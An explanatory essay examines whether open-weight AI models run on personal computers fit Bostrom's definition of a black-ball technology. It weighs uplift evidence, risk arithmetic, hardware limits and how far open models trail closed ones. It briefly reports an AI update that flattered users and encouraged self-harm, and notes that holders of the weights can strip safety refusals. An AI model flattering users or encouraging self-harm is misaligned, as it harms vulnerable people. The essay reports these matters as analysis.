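# Are open-weight AI models on personal hardware a black-ball technology?

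## What a black ball is and what running a model at home means

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies have released such models, and people run the smaller ones on their own laptops and phones. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a black ball as a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Whether open-weight models on personal computers fit that definition depends on what it requires and on what changes when a model runs at home instead of on its developer's servers.

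### The urn of inventions

Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Others have been shades of gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. Nobody has yet drawn a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful technology policy. Inventions have ruined civilizations before, but not the ones that invented them. For instance, European ocean travel and military reach could count as a black-ball event for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

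People can take balls out of the urn but cannot put them back. "Technology" here includes scientific ideas, procedures and ways of organizing people as well as machines, so a downloadable file could count as a black ball just as a bomb could.

The main illustration is Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed to read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine", went for a walk and conceived the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had been different and making a bomb had only required sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

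Secrecy fails in this imagined history because Szilard cannot persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Physicists in other countries would make the discovery anyway. Controlling materials also fails, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Nihilists, extortionists and people who merely want to see what would happen destroy many cities. In the optimistic version, the survivors live without glass or electricity, watched by informers and subject to police raids. In the pessimistic version, law and order collapse into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons, and the fighting stops only when nobody can put a bomb together.

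In the real history, only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote, and no group outside government is believed ever to have had one. Treaties are part of the reason, but the difficulty of producing fissile material is a large part too, and it made fission a gray ball rather than a black one. A single bomb could destroy a city in both the real history and Bostrom's imagined one, but far fewer people could build a bomb in the real history.

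### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More precisely, it is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition, his name for the present world order, has three features. First, preventive policing is limited because no state can watch its people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Second, global governance is limited because there is no reliable way to solve worldwide coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake. Third, the world has a great many actors with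 diverse motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, but a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom argues that for any act, however immoral or self-defeating, some small fraction of humanity would choose it, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. The people in this residual need not belong to a movement with a programme. Threats of punishment do little to stop them, so safety depends on their lacking the means.

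"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP lasting over a decade. With just over eight billion people alive, 15% is about 1.2 billion deaths. Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because the paper is about whether the harm would be bad enough to justify drastic remedies such as mass surveillance. The threshold is still far above what people ordinarily mean by a catastrophe, so a technology that kills thousands can still be a gray ball.

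Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. Even if it is true, ruin is not certain. A period of vulnerability ends if affordable protection arrives, and far stronger policing or global governance could hold off the danger until then. Of the several kinds of vulnerability the paper describes, Type-1 is the most relevant to a tool that millions of people have. In a Type-1 vulnerability, which "easy nukes" illustrates, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.

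### Weights, and who holds them

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of AI risks and how to manage them, the leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Copying the finished weights costs next to nothing, which is why the decision to publish them matters.

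With a closed model, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its partners control. Some closed models are used only inside the company, while others are available to customers through an app or an interface that accepts requests from their programs. With an open-weight model, users get the weights. People often call such models "open source", but developers commonly keep back the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and change the model but can't rebuild it (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Licences may forbid certain uses, but they are hard to enforce once the weights have been released. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

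Many users run open-weight models on machines rented from a cloud company, which could in principle notice what they do. When a model runs locally, on a computer its user owns, there is no provider between the user and the model. The computer's hardware limits how capable a model it can run.

The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse and cut people off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can do this centrally for open weights, which makes it hard for researchers to learn how far a model has spread and what people do with it. Records of misuse come largely from companies that watch their own services, so for models run locally, a lack of recorded cases is weaker evidence that misuse is rare.

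Release is also irreversible. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. Websites that host models can take one down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

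Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm. People who hold the weights can remove these safeguards far more easily than customers of a closed service can. The difference is one of degree, because users sometimes get around closed models' refusals too, and thieves could steal closed weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Even without safeguards, a model may lack the knowledge needed to help with serious harm.

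### What defenders of open weights claim

The case for open weights has broad backing in the industry. On July 24, 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the early signatories. Google and OpenAI joined within days, although they offer mostly closed models, and Anthropic had not signed at the time, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) covers a similar appeal in December by the Business Software Alliance, which stressed lower costs.

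Privacy is the most direct of the claimed benefits. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, imagines a dissident using AI to plan a protest overnight. Her questions stay on her laptop if the model runs there, but a commercial service keeps them on its servers, where a government can demand them or a spy can steal them. Gladstein admits that local AI is at an early stage and that phone-sized models are too weak for the assistants activists need. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, made a commercial version of the same argument when it listed the ability to use a model without sharing data with third parties among the benefits of open weights.

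A related claim is that open weights make users less dependent on AI companies. A business that holds the weights cannot be locked into one supplier, and it can use a cheap specialized model for tasks that don't need a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. People with little money can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking without paying to train one from scratch. Özcan and colleagues caution that few studies measure the economic value of open-weight models specifically, and that estimates rely on older findings about open-source software.

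Researchers benefit because they can examine the model itself. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent groups do safety research on a model close to the frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists safety research and the decentralization of power as benefits, but warns that the risks of open weights are fundamentally hard to manage.

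Finally, the July letter argues that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to find and repair weaknesses, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The letter also concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace.

These four claims are not equally certain. Privacy follows almost from the definition of a locally run model. The claim about defence is a prediction that protection will keep pace with attack, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls that balance uncertain. Only the defence claim bears directly on Bostrom's definition, because better defences would make devastation less likely. A technology can be useful to nearly everyone and still be a black ball if a few people can devastate the world with it.

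### Uplift

Much of the evidence about dangerous AI takes the form of measurements of uplift: how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they already have, usually the internet. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI).

A value of 1 means that the model made no difference, and a value of 5 means that people did five times as well.

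The comparison matters because alarming output proves little by itself. If a model gives a dangerous-looking answer that is also in a library book, the person asking has gained convenience but no new ability. Vaccaro and colleagues object that developers often stop their adversarial tests once harmful text appears, without checking whether anyone could act on it or could have done as well with a search engine. They recommend comparing three groups: people with ordinary tools, people with those tools and AI, and the AI alone. The AI-only group shows whether the people using AI contributed anything or just passed on the model's work.

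If one person in a thousand succeeds without AI and five in a thousand succeed with it, the ratio U is 5, but 995 people still fail with AI. For a Type-1 vulnerability, the number of people who can succeed matters as much as the ratio. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat such a result as a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked, which calls for the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, though, the group without AI can also score zero by chance.

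It is becoming harder to find a comparison group that gets no help from AI. Search engines now include AI answers, and more of the web is AI-written, so people "without AI" may still be getting some help from it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, notes this problem and adds that participants with money at stake may break the rules. Two reports of "uplift" may also describe different things, because organizations use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organization RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI institute reserves the term for harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next.

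Policymakers apply the same reasoning when they ask about marginal risk, the danger that a new open-weight model adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions can accumulate. If each model is compared with a baseline that includes earlier releases, each added risk can look minor while the total grows large.

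### Direct harm and faster invention

Uplift studies measure what a person can do with a model now. AI could also matter by changing what people invent next. Bostrom's paper illustrates how one invention can lead to others with a more realistic version of its urn, in which strings or elastic bands tie some balls together, so that pulling one out drags others along. A crowd of people reaches in at once in search of "gold and glory, and citations".

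The title question is therefore two questions. The first is whether a locally run model directly enables mass destruction by giving a member of the apocalyptic residual an ability they would otherwise lack. The answer depends on what such models can do, what people achieve with them, and which obstacles remain in the work done away from a computer. The second is whether AI speeds up research in general, so that other black balls are drawn from the urn sooner. That could happen even if no one misused a model at home, and it applies to closed models in company laboratories at least as much as to open ones on personal computers.

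## What would make a locally run model a black ball

Whether a locally run model directly enables mass destruction depends on how many people could use it to cause harm and how much harm each could do. Bostrom combines the two in his definition of a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that it makes devastation extremely likely. He quantifies devastation but not "extremely likely", so anyone applying the definition as a test has to choose a probability.

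Bostrom's threshold for devastation is well above anything in modern history. Killing 15% of the world's population would be more than twice the share killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Bostrom notes that world GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years, which is far short of his economic threshold.

### Ease against destructiveness

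The more destructive a single incident is, the less easy it needs to be to cause. According to Bostrom, a technology can therefore be a Type-1 vulnerability if almost anyone can use it to do moderate harm, or if a small group willing to make some effort can use it to do extreme harm.

Bostrom compares two imaginary technologies. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people work for a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. This might not be a civilizational vulnerability, because most cities would probably survive, although a well-resourced terrorist group would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same five people spend a year producing a biological agent that can kill billions from a single point of release. This is a civilizational vulnerability, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

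The two cases involve the same skill, team and labour. Evidence about how easy a task is, such as a trial in which AI helps novices with it, therefore cannot show whether a locally run model is a black ball unless we also know how much harm one success would do.

Attackers do not have to cooperate for their harm to add up. In the original "easy nukes" story, no single person could build and deliver hundreds of bombs without getting caught, but civilization falls because hundreds of people, acting separately, each destroy one city.

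### One person in a million

Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would not be deterred by any threat of punishment. One in a million of the world's 8.2 billion people is 8,200. If each of them carried out one successful attack that killed 1,000 people, 8.2 million would die, about 1/150 of the 15% threshold of 1.23 billion deaths. The table shows what reaching the threshold would require at different levels of harm per attack.

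| Deaths per successful attack | Successes that add up to 1.23 billion deaths | What this asks of 8,200 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,230,000 | 150 successes each |
| 1 million | 1,230 | 15% succeed once |
| 10 million | 123 | 1.5% succeed once |
| 100 million | 13 | 0.16% succeed once |
| 1.23 billion | 1 | one person succeeds |

In the last row, what matters is the chance that at least one person succeeds. If *n* people each have an independent chance *p*, that chance is

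1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 8,200 people each have a 1 in 8,200 chance, the combined chance is about 63%. That is alarming, but arguably not "extremely likely". To reach 95%, each person would need a chance of about 1 in 2,700. At one in a million each, the combined chance is only 0.8%.

Most of these inputs are guesses. The population is known and the 15% threshold is stipulated, but nobody has counted the residual, and Bostrom offers one in a million as a plausible figure without deriving it. The number of willing people must also depend on the act. Bostrom points out that far fewer people would use or threaten to use a nuclear weapon than would carry out a malicious hack, so the same 8,200 should not really appear in every row. And if an attack takes a team of five, 8,200 people make at most 1,640 teams, assuming they can find one another.

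Another assumption, and perhaps the weakest, is that each person succeeds or fails independently. An attack may be impossible for some biological or physical reason that nobody has noticed, in which case all 8,200 would fail. Or one person might publish a method that works, which would raise the others' chances.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), by the physician John Sotos, adds time to the same reasoning. If *E* people, groups or states are able to end civilization, and each has a chance *P* of doing so in a given year, the chance that civilization survives for *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). The median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years, so doubling the number of capable actors halves it.

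To estimate *E*, Sotos searched a database of medical research and found roughly 180,000 people who had each written at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilization each year, the median survival time would be 3.8 years, according to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), which uses the same equation. With 2,755 actors, it would be 251 years.

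The 180,000 researchers stand in for people who could exploit a dangerous technique that Sotos calls "yet-to-be-described", and the yearly probability is an assumption, so neither figure is a forecast. The model is more useful for showing how strongly the answer depends on two quantities that nobody has measured.

### Why halving the residual helps so little

Bostrom argues that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization would cut Type-1 risk by only perhaps 5 or 10%.

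His reason is that it's uncertain how destructive a new technology will be. If an invention lets an average person kill at least a million people, he considers it about equally likely that the true figure is one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could therefore be one, a dozen or a thousand, with each factor of ten given about the same weight (a log-uniform prior).

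A simple formula reproduces Bostrom's figures, though he doesn't give one himself. Let *A* be the number of people who would attack and succeed, and suppose that the number required is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten between 1 and 10ᵏ. The chance that *A* is large enough is then log₁₀(*A*)/*k*. Halving *A* subtracts log₁₀(2), or about 0.30, from the numerator, so the risk falls by a proportion of 0.30/log₁₀(*A*). That is 10% if *A* is 1,000, 8% if it is 8,200 and 5% if it is a million.

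The same reasoning applies when the number of capable attackers grows. On this prior, an AI model that doubled an already large number of capable attackers would raise the risk by only 5 to 10%, while one that multiplied the number by a hundred would raise the risk substantially. For example, if one person in 100 has the skill for some attack, and skill is unrelated to motive, then 82 of the 8,200 people with the motive also have the skill. If a model gave everyone the skill, and skill was all they lacked, that number would rise to 8,200 and the risk would roughly double.

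But skill and motive may well be related. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warning that most individual attackers are disturbed people and that the unskilled ones might have gained the most from AI. If skilled people seldom want mass murder, fewer than 82 people have both the skill and the motive today, and a tool that supplied the skill would change more than the example suggests. Amodei also cites evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, so some people do have both.

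The 5 to 10% figure also depends on there already being many capable attackers. In the formula above, going from two attackers to four doubles the risk. Bostrom makes a related exception for the first years of a technology, when it still requires special equipment and expertise. If only the staff of certain laboratories could use it, screening job applicants could meaningfully reduce the risk and allow time for other protections. A model that did the expert's part of the work could shorten that period.

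### Knowledge without materials

Governments can also restrict materials, instruments and facilities. Bostrom calls this a great way to reduce some gray-ball threats. It fails if too many parts of the economy need the ingredients, or if the ingredients are already widely available when someone makes the discovery, as glass, metal and batteries are in the "easy nukes" scenario.

Nuclear weapons illustrate how much such control can achieve after the knowledge has spread. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a bomb. *Which Future?*, by the scientist Michael Nielsen (2026), reports that the remark prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. Neither design has led to a homemade bomb, as far as anyone knows. Nielsen says the bottleneck is fissile material, which the nuclear states still control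 fairly well.

Sotos builds this point into his definition of *E*, which counts only actors with the "full stack", meaning those who can make or obtain a weapon and also deliver it on a sufficient scale. Bomb designs are comparatively well known, yet he puts *E* for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. He adds that self-spreading biological weapons would make delivery simpler but would not remove the problem.

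We can also imagine a world where only a lack of knowledge prevents catastrophe. Nielsen's earlier essay *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) describes a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and a surface covered in magnesium dust. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release oxygen, so a magnesium fire would sweep across the planet. Anyone who understood the chemistry could easily start one. On that planet, a chemistry textbook or a small AI model trained on one could be a black ball.

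The computer scientist Bill Joy warned in 2000 that Earth was heading in this direction. In an essay excerpted on a University of Washington course page, he predicted that dangerous uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would not require large facilities or rare raw materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use ..." This empirical claim could be true of some technologies but not others.

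A locally run model can supply knowledge and do some intellectual work, but it cannot supply materials, so its effect depends on what is stopping people now. Suppose that one successful attack would devastate civilization, that one in ten of the 8,200 motivated people has the necessary knowledge, and that one in a million people with that knowledge would get past every other obstacle. If a model gave all 8,200 the knowledge, the chance of at least one success would rise from 0.08% to 0.8%. If one in 1,000 would get past the other obstacles instead, the chance would rise from 56% to more than 99.9%.

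These invented numbers show why a tenfold uplift in knowledge can make almost no difference in one case and be decisive in another. In biology, an attacker also needs practical skill and laboratory work, and the history of weapons programmes is the best guide to how large these obstacles are. A cyberattacker needs little equipment beyond a computer, so the main uncertainty is how much damage an attack can do.

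Knowledge can also weaken control over materials. Bostrom opposes research that would let people enrich uranium with less energy or in a smaller plant, because the difficulty of enrichment is a protection. He notes that the rules in biology still focus on access to samples of dangerous organisms, although information and technology are increasingly the main concern. The rules also vary between countries, so someone with bad intentions can look for the country with the laxest ones.

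### Whether a general-purpose tool can be a ball

An AI model can count as a ball in Bostrom's urn even though people use the same file to write letters, fix code and study for exams, and any weapon would be a separate thing. Bostrom uses "technology" in the broadest sense and counts even ideologies, concepts and memes as potential black balls, though they have no single use either. Nearly all uses of a model are harmless, but that doesn't rule out a Type-1 vulnerability, which depends on what a tiny minority does.

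The objection is more persuasive as a point about where to put the blame. The glass, metal and batteries in "easy nukes" had many peaceful uses, and the black ball was the discovery of how to combine them. A model that helps an attacker write emails and keep notes is like the battery, while one that gives anyone who asks a complete and workable means of mass destruction is like the discovery, even if it also has harmless uses.

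The term "black ball" would be too broad if it covered every technology that led to something terrible, because physics itself might then qualify. Nielsen observes that quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology but also underpinned nuclear weapons, and that it is hard to see how anyone could have had the benefits without the dangers. A stricter test is whether the model gives attackers an ability they lacked and could not easily have got elsewhere.

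### Vulnerabilities that need no apocalyptic residual

Bostrom describes three other types of vulnerability, in which devastation results from ordinary motives or from bad luck.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike", a world in which whichever nuclear power attacks first can destroy the other's weapons and survive relatively unscathed. He lists AI among the technologies that might one day create such incentives. He also describes a race to build superintelligence, in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or give up its lead to someone more reckless. Type-2a is more relevant to frontier models than to models people run at home, because states and large companies are not limited to models that fit on a laptop.

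In Type-2b, a great many people each gain from a slightly damaging act, as with greenhouse gas emissions if they caused 15 or 20 degrees of warming. Bostrom suggests that a gain of less than 1% of annual income might tempt half the world's population into such an act. Locally run models could fit this pattern if huge numbers of people used them for petty fraud or other small abuses that together wrecked something everyone depends on. Releasing open weights has a similar structure, since each developer gains customers or prestige while adding a little to a shared risk. For either to be a black ball, though, the small harms would have to add up to something like halving the world economy for a decade.

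Type-0 is accidental devastation. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. A smaller surprise occurred in 1954, when the American Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 because the designers had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. The AI equivalent would be a widely copied model with a catastrophic property that every test had missed. Bostrom counts a case as Type-0 only if the people in charge would have gone ahead even when well coordinated, because they mistakenly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. If a company releases a model despite warning signs because its rivals are about to release theirs, the cause is a failure of coordination, so the case is closer to Type-2a.

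### Four possible verdicts

A locally run model is a black ball in itself if it makes devastation extremely likely when combined with things people can easily obtain. Needing a computer and electricity does not disqualify it, just as "easy nukes" still needed a battery. The evidence would have to cover every step from intending mass death to causing it. Correct answers to difficult biology questions would not be enough, because they don't show that the person asking could act on them.

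The second possibility is that such a model is one component of a black ball. The vulnerable world hypothesis refers to a "set of capabilities", so several technologies can create a vulnerability that none of them creates alone. For instance, a model might supply expertise while a future machine supplies the materials or does the practical work. Nielsen calls it "dysergy" when discoveries that are only moderately worrying separately become much worse together.

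One test of whether the model is a necessary component is whether devastation would still be extremely likely without it. This resembles the marginal-risk approach, which had broad support by early 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). But if any one of ten models could complete the set, removing one would change nothing, so the marginal risk of each is close to zero even though the world is vulnerable. The test therefore makes more sense when applied to locally run models as a class.

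A model could also be an accelerator, which speeds up the discovery of other technologies, some of which might be black balls. In *ASI existential risk*, a talk about artificial superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task), Nielsen (2025) agrees with the objection that the real worry is human ingenuity in general rather than AI. But he replies that such AI would be a "supercharger" for ingenuity and could quickly uncover dangers that might otherwise have taken centuries to find. Classifying a model as an accelerator requires separate evidence about how much AI speeds up research and whether protective inventions speed up as much.

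If none of these applies, locally run models are a gray ball, meaning they do harm, perhaps serious harm, that civilization survives. That harm could still be intolerable. The 8.2 million deaths in the example above would be one of the worst atrocities in history but fall far short of Bostrom's threshold.

More than one verdict can apply to the same model, which might be a gray ball for its users and an accelerator for researchers. The verdicts can also change over time even if the model doesn't. Nielsen points out that the existence of a "recipe for ruin", his term for a simple and immensely destructive technology, depends on facts about the world as well as on the laws of physics. For example, whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends on the immunity people already have. He later suggested asking how vulnerable the world is instead of whether it is vulnerable, since vulnerability is a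 matter of degree and shifts as technology and institutions change.

A developer might release an open-weight model that is harmless by every available test, and a later invention might then supply the missing component. Since nobody can recall released weights, as Özcan and colleagues stress, withdrawing the model would not be a reliable remedy. Protection would have to come from other measures, such as better defences or control over the other components.

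## Which models personal computers can run, and how far they trail the frontier

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one on a broad index of AI ability. That model is roughly a hundred times too big to run on an ordinary home computer. The models that fit are probably closer to a year behind. People debating open weights sometimes combine the short lag of the largest models with the wide availability of the smallest ones, and so overstate what people have at home.

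### Why memory is the main limit

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token the computer has to read through the weights, so it needs to keep them in fast memory. Their size is easy to estimate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

At 4 bits each, 30 billion parameters take about 15 GB of memory and a trillion take about 500 GB. The text the model is working on takes some more.

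Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. Quantization shrinks a model by rounding its weights to fewer bits, which loses some quality. The loss can be small. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, ran an 8-bit version of a Chinese model and still reproduced the developer's scores on a science test and a mathematics test. Home users often go down to 4 bits, which cuts the weights to a quarter of their 16-bit size but usually loses more quality.

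Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters. The download is 2.22 TB at 16 bits, 1.17 TB at 8 bits and 626 GB at 4 bits, according to TrustList's *Ergo*, a directory entry based on Amazon's documents. The formula gives 2.2 TB, 1.1 TB and 550 GB. The 4-bit file is larger than predicted, probably because it stores some numbers at higher precision.

Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it uses only some of its parameters (55 billion) for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

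A computer without enough memory for a model can still run it by reading weights from disk, but very slowly. At 4 bits, Ergo's 55 billion active parameters take up 27.5 GB, so a disk that reads 7 GB a second would need about four seconds per token. A thousand-token answer would take more than an hour. An agent, a model that works through a long task by itself, might write a million tokens, which would take more than six weeks. A patient user could get short answers this way, but not much sustained work.

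### Three kinds of hardware

Some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. Özcan and colleagues argue against judging them as one group. The table sorts some recent models by the hardware they need, with sizes calculated from the formula.

| Hardware | Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming graphics card | Google's Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 16 GB |
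| One gaming graphics card | Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 18 GB |
| Costly workstation | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 60 GB |
| Costly workstation | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 118 GB |
| Rented servers | Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 500 GB |
| Rented servers | Amazon's Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB |
| Rented servers | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 trillion | 1,500 GB |

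Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory and cost under $2,500 in August 2025. It can hold a 4-bit model of 30 or 35 billion parameters with memory left over. Most laptops and all phones can hold only smaller models. In May 2026 Intelligibberish (2026), a hobbyist newsletter, rated Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 family the best choice for consumer cards and said nobody with consumer hardware could run a new 128-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral.

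Models of that size need a workstation with several graphics cards or unusually large memory, which can cost from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands. A university department, a small business or a dedicated hobbyist might own one, but few households do.

The most capable open models are larger still. Ergo's 4-bit file would fill the memory of 20 RTX 5090s. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes that model as "3T-class", which implies about 47 cards. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Even CAISI used cloud servers with data-centre chips to test large open models. A company or a rich criminal group could buy such machines and run the model itself, but nearly everyone else has to rent servers from a provider.

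Only the models in the first two rows could be run privately by millions of people, so these models matter most for a Type-1 vulnerability.

### How far the best open models trail the best closed ones

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take an open model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. The leading American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

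The lag measured on any one day depends heavily on release dates, so Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, calculates an average. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is generous to open models because it counts a closed model as matched if the open one outscores it in at least 5% of random resamplings of the data. When Epoch required the open model to have a higher score, the lag rose to six months.

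CAISI (2026) used a method from exam design called item response theory, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. In April 2026 it found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. The best closed model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model released six months before it.

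The lag also depends on the kind of task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave four to seven months in July 2026. The four-month figure came from narrow tasks and the seven-month figure from long simulated attacks, which the institute considers weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave six to seven months in October 2026.

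Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) puts the lag at about six months, a fair summary of estimates that range from two to eight months. The low estimates come mostly from public benchmarks, and the high ones from tests that developers could not prepare for.

### Why the practical gap may be wider

Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not, which raises its score more than its general ability. Amazon's results are the clearest sign of this. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Amazon (2026) reports 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 74.2% for Ergo and 71.3% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. On tasks from Amazon's businesses that the company had kept out of training, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3%, Ergo 65.4% and Kimi 58.6%. Amazon was advertising Ergo, so it had little reason to exaggerate a rival's lead.

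The same private test also gives an upper bound on the gap. Ergo beat the 55.3% scored by GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. By that comparison Ergo was less than eight months behind, though a test made from Amazon's work might favor Amazon's model.

CAISI found a similar discrepancy with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report suggested a lag of two months, while CAISI's tests suggested eight. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, including some that were not public. On one of these, which involves rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

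Easy tests also hide differences between models. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek scored 96 or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100%. With both models so near the maximum, these scores don't measure how much better one is at harder work.

None of these estimates includes closed models that companies have built but not released, a limitation Raschka and Epoch both mention. The true frontier is therefore further ahead than the public one.

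Other errors make the lag look longer than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on an online forum, points out that the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky result, a problem known as the "winner's curse". If testers run more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances to cross it early by luck. UK AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them. These errors are probably smaller than the many points open models lose on unfamiliar tasks, so the practical lag is probably longer than the benchmark figure.

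### How far home computers trail the frontier

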